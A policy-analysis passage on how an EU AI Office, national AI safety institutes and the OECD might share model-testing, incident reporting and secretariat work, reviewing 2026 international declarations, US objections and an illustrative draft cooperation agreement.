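*Looking ahead* is the most detailed public proposal for dividing work between the AI Office and a national institute. It distinguishes four levels of working together and gives conditions for each.

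| Level | Meaning | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration | Teams from both bodies work on one problem together | Little sensitive information, plus urgency, a problem too large for one body or a strong need for compatible results |
| Coordination | Each body adjusts its own work to fit the other's | Low security risk and complementary skills |
| Communication | The bodies inform each other without expecting the other to change its plans | Both gain from shared knowledge, and little of it is sensitive |
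| Separation | Each body works alone | Sensitive or proprietary information, different priorities, or contact that costs more than it is worth |

Most tasks have parts that belong at different levels. For example, the two bodies could jointly test models already on sale, agree on who evaluates which systems, and share their testing software, but keep to themselves any test that needs secret information or special access.

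The first three levels all require that little of the information is sensitive, so sensitive work almost automatically falls under separation. The framework has no level for two bodies that share a secret and protect it together, as allied intelligence services routinely do. This omission is serious because the results a regulator most needs to see are often sensitive.

When the brief appeared, the AI Office had not yet evaluated a model and was still looking for a lead scientific adviser, and the Commission could not yet fine a model provider. The British institute had already evaluated 16 models. The brief's advice has since held up well for developing test methods, less well for testing new models and badly for incidents.

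**Developing test methods.** Tests of ordinary abilities meet the conditions for collaboration, because the tasks are mostly public and the results have to be comparable. The Network's joint tests and its July 2026 guidance followed this approach, and the access disputes did not interrupt it. *Looking ahead* proposes that the British institute lead on new methods and the most advanced abilities, while the AI Office standardises methods and fits them into regulation, which is roughly how the work has developed. The brief also proposes that the two bodies pay researchers to rotate between their offices. This might help more than additional meetings, since testers rarely write down everything they know about a test.

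**Testing new models.** The brief's conditions place tests of an unreleased model for dangerous abilities under separation. The drawback became clear in spring 2026, when the British institute had tested Mythos Preview and European authorities knew very little about it. Two bodies can test separately and still tell each other that a test took place and what kind of risk it concerned. The brief is compatible with this, since it describes agreement on the less sensitive parts of such tests as valuable.

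Its suggestion to agree on who evaluates which systems also needs care. If the British institute and the AI Office had divided the work by company and the institute had taken Anthropic, the AI Office would have had no staff who knew Anthropic's models when the company left the institute out of testing for Mythos 5.1. Dividing the work by type of risk, with one body leading on biological weapons and the other on loss of control, would have let both keep some experience with every company.

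**Reporting incidents.** *Looking ahead* recommends communication here because the two bodies have different mandates and definitions. This works only if both have reports to exchange, and companies still have no duty to report incidents to the British institute. The brief also recommends that each body separately monitor highly sensitive incidents, such as cybersecurity incidents at AI companies. Many of the worst cases of 2026, including the Hugging Face attack, were close to that description.

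Such a case is also urgent, and urgency is one of the conditions for collaboration. The brief has no rule for cases that are both urgent and sensitive. A sensible rule would be to share within a day whatever lets others protect themselves, such as the software flaw the agent exploited, and to hold back the rest until someone has investigated.

### Where to put a secretariat

A secretariat is a permanent office that does a group's administrative work. *Safer together*, which dates from shortly before the Network first met in November 2024, lists many possible jobs for a Network secretariat, including aligning research plans, running working groups, handling admissions and finding money. It also compares three ways to host one. Members could take turns, as G7 countries do with the presidency, one country could host it permanently, or an organisation such as the OECD or the UN could host it.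 The ratings below build on that comparison.

| | Rotating | Fixed in one country | Inside the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fair, but slower at each handover | Best | Slow when members disagree |
| Secrecy | Each new host needs secure systems and cleared staff | Good if the host already has both | Weakest |
| Neutrality | Good over several terms | Weak | Good, but one member can block a decision |
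| Funding | Hard for poorer members | Depends on one government's budget | Shared |
| Reach | The members and each host's contacts | The members and the host's partners | More than 40 countries |

The UK's role is closest to a secretariat fixed in one country, since the announcement gave no date for passing it to another country. This has probably helped the Network work faster. Yearly terms would have meant at least one handover in the 20 months before the Network's first guidance, and the new host might have had other priorities.

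Britain is not an ideal neutral host, however. Its institute depends on American companies for models and on the American government not to interfere. If another member complained that the US was blocking its access to models, Britain, as Coordinator, would risk its own access by taking up the complaint. The OECD would risk less because it doesn't test models, but the US is also an OECD member and could prevent a decision it disliked.

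An international organisation's legal immunity would protect it from lawsuits but not from leaks. *Safer together* counts that immunity as an advantage because it would give the institutes a secure and neutral place to work together, but an office that serves dozens of governments is a poor place to keep instructions for getting past a model's safeguards. A British secretariat would have staff with security clearance and secure links to close allies, but those links don't include the AI Office, which would still need a separate way to receive secrets.

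An organisation like the OECD could ask members to contribute in proportion to the size of their economies. This is fairer than having one government pay for everything, and Kenya could afford its share. It would also make the US the largest contributor, so a US withdrawal would cut the budget more than any other member's.

Splitting the work is probably best. Britain could continue to organise the technical work for a fixed term of three or four years, after which the members would renew its term or choose another host. The OECD could keep the public records, which need wide reach and a stable host more than speed or secrecy. Two offices would cost more than one and would have to keep each other informed, but neither would have to do a job it is badly suited to.

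### Specialisation and overlap

Few people can test whether an AI model helps with biological weapons, and every institute wants to hire them. *Safer together* points out that the bodies would compete less for the same staff if each concentrated on one field. Companies would also face fewer repeated tests. The AI Office would benefit in particular, because its safety unit of just over 40 people cannot build a strong team in every field.

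To illustrate the trade-off, suppose four bodies each have eight weeks of expert time to test a new model for four risks. If every body tests for every risk, each test gets only two weeks, and all four teams may find the same easy flaws. If each body takes a different risk, each test gets eight weeks, but no other body checks the result. If each takes two risks, every risk can be tested by two teams for four weeks each.

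The main argument for overlap is that teams make mistakes, as the error in Singapore's maths score showed. Supporters of specialisation can reply that outsiders could check a sample of the specialist's transcripts without repeating the whole test. Such checks work well for maths questions but less well for biological weapons, where each additional reader is a security risk. They also would not reveal an attack that the specialist did not think to try.

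Overlap can also protect an institute if a partner loses access to models. In June 2026, President Trump told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. At their summit that month, the G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that might let selected countries or companies avoid such restrictions. An institute that had stopped testing for hacking ability because a partner did it better would have had little to fall back on if that partner lost its access.

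But a second tester is good insurance only if the two are unlikely to lose access at the same time. Suppose two institutes outside the US each have a 20 percent chance of losing access to a company's models in a given year. If the losses are independent, the chance that both lose access is 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose that most of the risk comes from an American order that would cut off both, with a 15 percent chance of such an order. Each institute then needs only about a 6 percent chance of losing access in some other way to bring its total risk to 20 percent. The chance that both lose access is

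0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 0.153,

or about 15 percent. The second institute has reduced the risk from 20 percent to 15, not to 4.

A second tester is therefore more useful if its access has a different basis from the first's. The AI Office can demand access to a model on the EU market, and a ban on foreign testers would not affect the American centre. British and Japanese testers who rely on the goodwill of the same American company give each other much less protection against losing access, although they can still catch each other's errors.

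*Looking ahead* adds that specialisation works if both sides benefit equally. A body is at a disadvantage if its partner's tools and results are useful only in the partner's own country. For instance, even a good test would not help the AI Office if it needed British intelligence. One specialist and some spot checks are enough for harmless tests, but the gravest risks justify paying for two teams, preferably with different kinds of access.

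### What the leaders proposed in 2026

National leaders took up these questions after the incidents of the summer. On 21 September, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint declaration. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) has 22 signatories, who come from 20 countries and the European Commission. They call for the following:

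- Companies should have transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation.
- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and give countries in all regions access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing international mechanisms and explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain levels of ability.

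The declaration's first signatories included Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the Commission's president. The US, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Five of the Network's ten members, including its Coordinator, did not sign at the launch. The Straits Times reported that eleven more countries, including France, had endorsed the declaration by late October.

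The declaration is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it creates no agency and sets no thresholds. Its organisers also disagree about who should take it forward. Stubb would like a UN institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, but he has left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. Støre wants the G7 and Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to do more because the two groups are smaller and more focused. InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026) reports both views and adds that the organisers deliberately did not ask for a pause in AI development. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, has proposed another body, for "technological stability".

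The declaration asks states to build on existing bodies but names neither the Network nor the OECD. A new institution that set standards would repeat work the Network, the OECD and ISO already do. None of these bodies verifies whether companies and governments have kept their promises, or convenes states when a model crosses a threshold. A new institution would be most useful if it kept to those two jobs and took its test methods from the Network.

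On 28 October, Støre and Stubb hosted an online meeting with 22 countries and the Commission. The participants discussed cooperation on managing risk, ways to build trust in the safety of advanced models, and common rules. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, argued against starting with an "elaborate new international architecture". CNA reports that he preferred voluntary projects, each led by a small group of interested countries from different regions. His incident pilot would be one of them. Small groups can start quickly and don't need American approval. But nobody is responsible for a task that no group chooses, and each group may write its own definitions.

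The initiative most clearly linked to existing work is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November with about 50 participants, including government leaders, researchers and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories promised a common framework, drawing on the Network's work, for evaluating and managing risk. They also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. They promised better early warnings for serious incidents and will consider a special mechanism for cooperating on them.

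A standard format for results would address a question the Network's members had left open since San Diego. The public repository would suit the OECD, which attended the meeting and already runs a catalogue of tools and an incident monitor.

BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists only 16 signatories: six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere. Google and Meta did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists Japan as a supporter, but BetaKit does not. Of the six countries on BetaKit's list, only Canada and France are members of the Network in their own right.

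Britain took part without signing. Its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the British institute's expertise and plans to give AI a prominent place in the G20 presidency, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that no official EU representatives took part. Leaving out the AI Office, the one body able to demand access to models, would create an obvious gap in a framework for evaluating them, though the Office could still contribute through the Network.

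Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. His criticism applies less to companies that sell their models in the EU, because the AI Office can enforce some of the same duties there. It applies fully to governments' promise to share results and warnings with each other, which no regulator can enforce.

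The initiatives have also begun to overlap. The September declaration, Singapore's pilot and the Paris Call all proposed sharing incident reports within seven weeks, and the OECD had already published a common form in 2025.

### Why the US objects

Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the UN Security Council on 23 September that the US "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". Anews' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026) reports that he urged each country to regulate AI for itself.

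One of his reasons was accountability. He said the American people's representatives would make the rules for them, and other governments should do the same for their own people. He also thinks global regulation would hold the technology back. The Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance* reports that he had argued in February that AI cannot bring a better future under bureaucracy and central control.

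At the Security Council, he added that the US had already worked with companies on testing, set up clearinghouses to coordinate fixes for software flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council* also reports that Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that AI was a race with China that the US must win. A government that sees AI this way has little interest in rules that might slow its own companies.

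The argument about accountability has some force, because a global regulator could impose rules on people who never elected it and cannot remove it. But none of the 2026 proposals would create such a regulator, at least not yet, and the American government's conduct suggests that it accepts looser cooperation. The US belongs to the Network and hosted its meeting in San Diego, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attended the Paris meeting.

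The advice to regulate nationally also conflicts with American policy on access. A government can hardly write good rules for models that its experts aren't allowed to examine. If the US wants other countries to make their own rules, it should give their testers reliable access to the models. The "trusted partners" scheme could provide this, depending on who qualifies.

Many analysts doubt that a standards body could achieve much without the US and China, according to Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. The article also reports that the countries pressing hardest for global safeguards mostly use AI rather than develop it. These countries have some influence as customers, and the EU's rules apply to American companies that sell there. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for international cooperation.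 For the next few years, though, an arrangement is much more likely to last if it is voluntary and technical and leaves enforcement to each government.

### A draft agreement

The following draft is an illustration that no government or organisation has proposed, and all its deadlines and thresholds are invented. The parties are a national institute outside the EU, the Commission (which would sign for the AI Office) and the OECD. The OECD's members work by consensus, so the draft gives the OECD only tasks close to its current work.

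| Task | Lead | What the lead shares, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Test methods | Institute | Tasks, settings and scoring rules go to the AI Office within 10 working days of first use. Harmless tests also go into the OECD's catalogue |
| Testing before release | Institute | A notice goes to the AI Office within 2 working days of a serious finding, with the model version and the type of risk |
| Testing after release | AI Office | A list of planned test subjects goes to the institute every quarter. General lessons follow when a case closes |
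| Incidents | AI Office for legal questions, institute for technical analysis | Either body tells the other within 24 hours about a flaw that outsiders need to fix |
| Company reports | AI Office for confidential reports, OECD for public ones | A table of matching questions, updated every year |
| Public record | OECD | Results that the other two have cleared, published within 30 days |

The parties would also agree to these terms:

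1. **Consent.** The institute asks each company to accept the two-day notice when they negotiate access. If a company refuses, the institute tells the AI Office that it will receive no notices about that company.
2. **Use.** The AI Office may use a notice to decide what to ask a company, but not as evidence for a fine. It remains free to collect its own evidence and use all its legal powers.
3. **Lost access.** If a company or government cuts off the institute's access, the institute tells the AI Office within two working days. The Office then considers testing the model itself, using the institute's methods.
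4. **Second team.** Both bodies test for help with biological weapons and for hacking ability. Once a year, each runs one of the other's tests to make sure it still can.
5. **Secrets.** No party has to break its own law or pass on classified information. The OECD receives only what it may publish.
6. **Technical disputes.** If two results differ by more than chance can explain, the bodies compare settings. If that does not settle the matter, a third testing team grades the transcripts again.
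7. **Other disputes.** The heads of the bodies concerned meet within 10 working days. If they disagree about sharing a document, the body that holds it decides.
8. **Ending.** Any party can leave with six months' notice. The others may keep using the methods they have received.

The second term is the most likely to cause an argument. Companies would have good reason to refuse consent without it, but it requires the AI Office to prove a flaw again from its own tests or the company's records. The Office would usually have to do that anyway. The seventh term favours whoever holds the information. A neutral arbitrator would be fairer, but no intelligence service would let an outsider decide whether to release its secrets.

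In a hypothetical technical dispute, the institute tests a model's hacking ability before release, and the model succeeds in 15 of 50 attempts (30 percent). The AI Office repeats the test after release, and the model succeeds in 6 of 50 (12 percent). If the true success rates were equal, a gap at least this large would occur only about 3 percent of the time. The two bodies compare their test settings and find no difference, so they call in a third team.

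That team finds that the AI Office's automated grader missed seven successes where the model took an unusual route. The corrected result is 13 out of 50, or 26 percent, and chance easily explains the remaining gap. If the Office had relied on its first result, it might have closed the case.

Article 78 limits who can serve as the third team. INESIA would be suitable because it is inside the EU, but its member LNE would have to stay out of the regrading if it had helped the AI Office with the original test.

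After a year, the parties would look for signs that the agreement was failing:

| Sign | Probable cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Office learns of more than a quarter of the institute's serious findings from the press | Companies are refusing consent, or the institute is sending notices late | Publish the number of companies that have refused |
| A company gives the institute fewer model versions than before | It fears the regulator | Put less detail in the notices |
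| Both bodies run the same test with the same settings on more than a third of the models they share | Nobody reads the quarterly list | Give one person in each body the job of comparing plans |
| One body cannot run the other's test in the yearly exercise | It has come to depend on its partner | Exchange staff for a few months |
| The OECD's public record has almost no readers | The entries are too general or too late | Add model names and settings, or close it |

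A year without disputes may mean that the two bodies obtained compatible results, or that they never compared them. They can find out by comparing their results on five models that both have tested.
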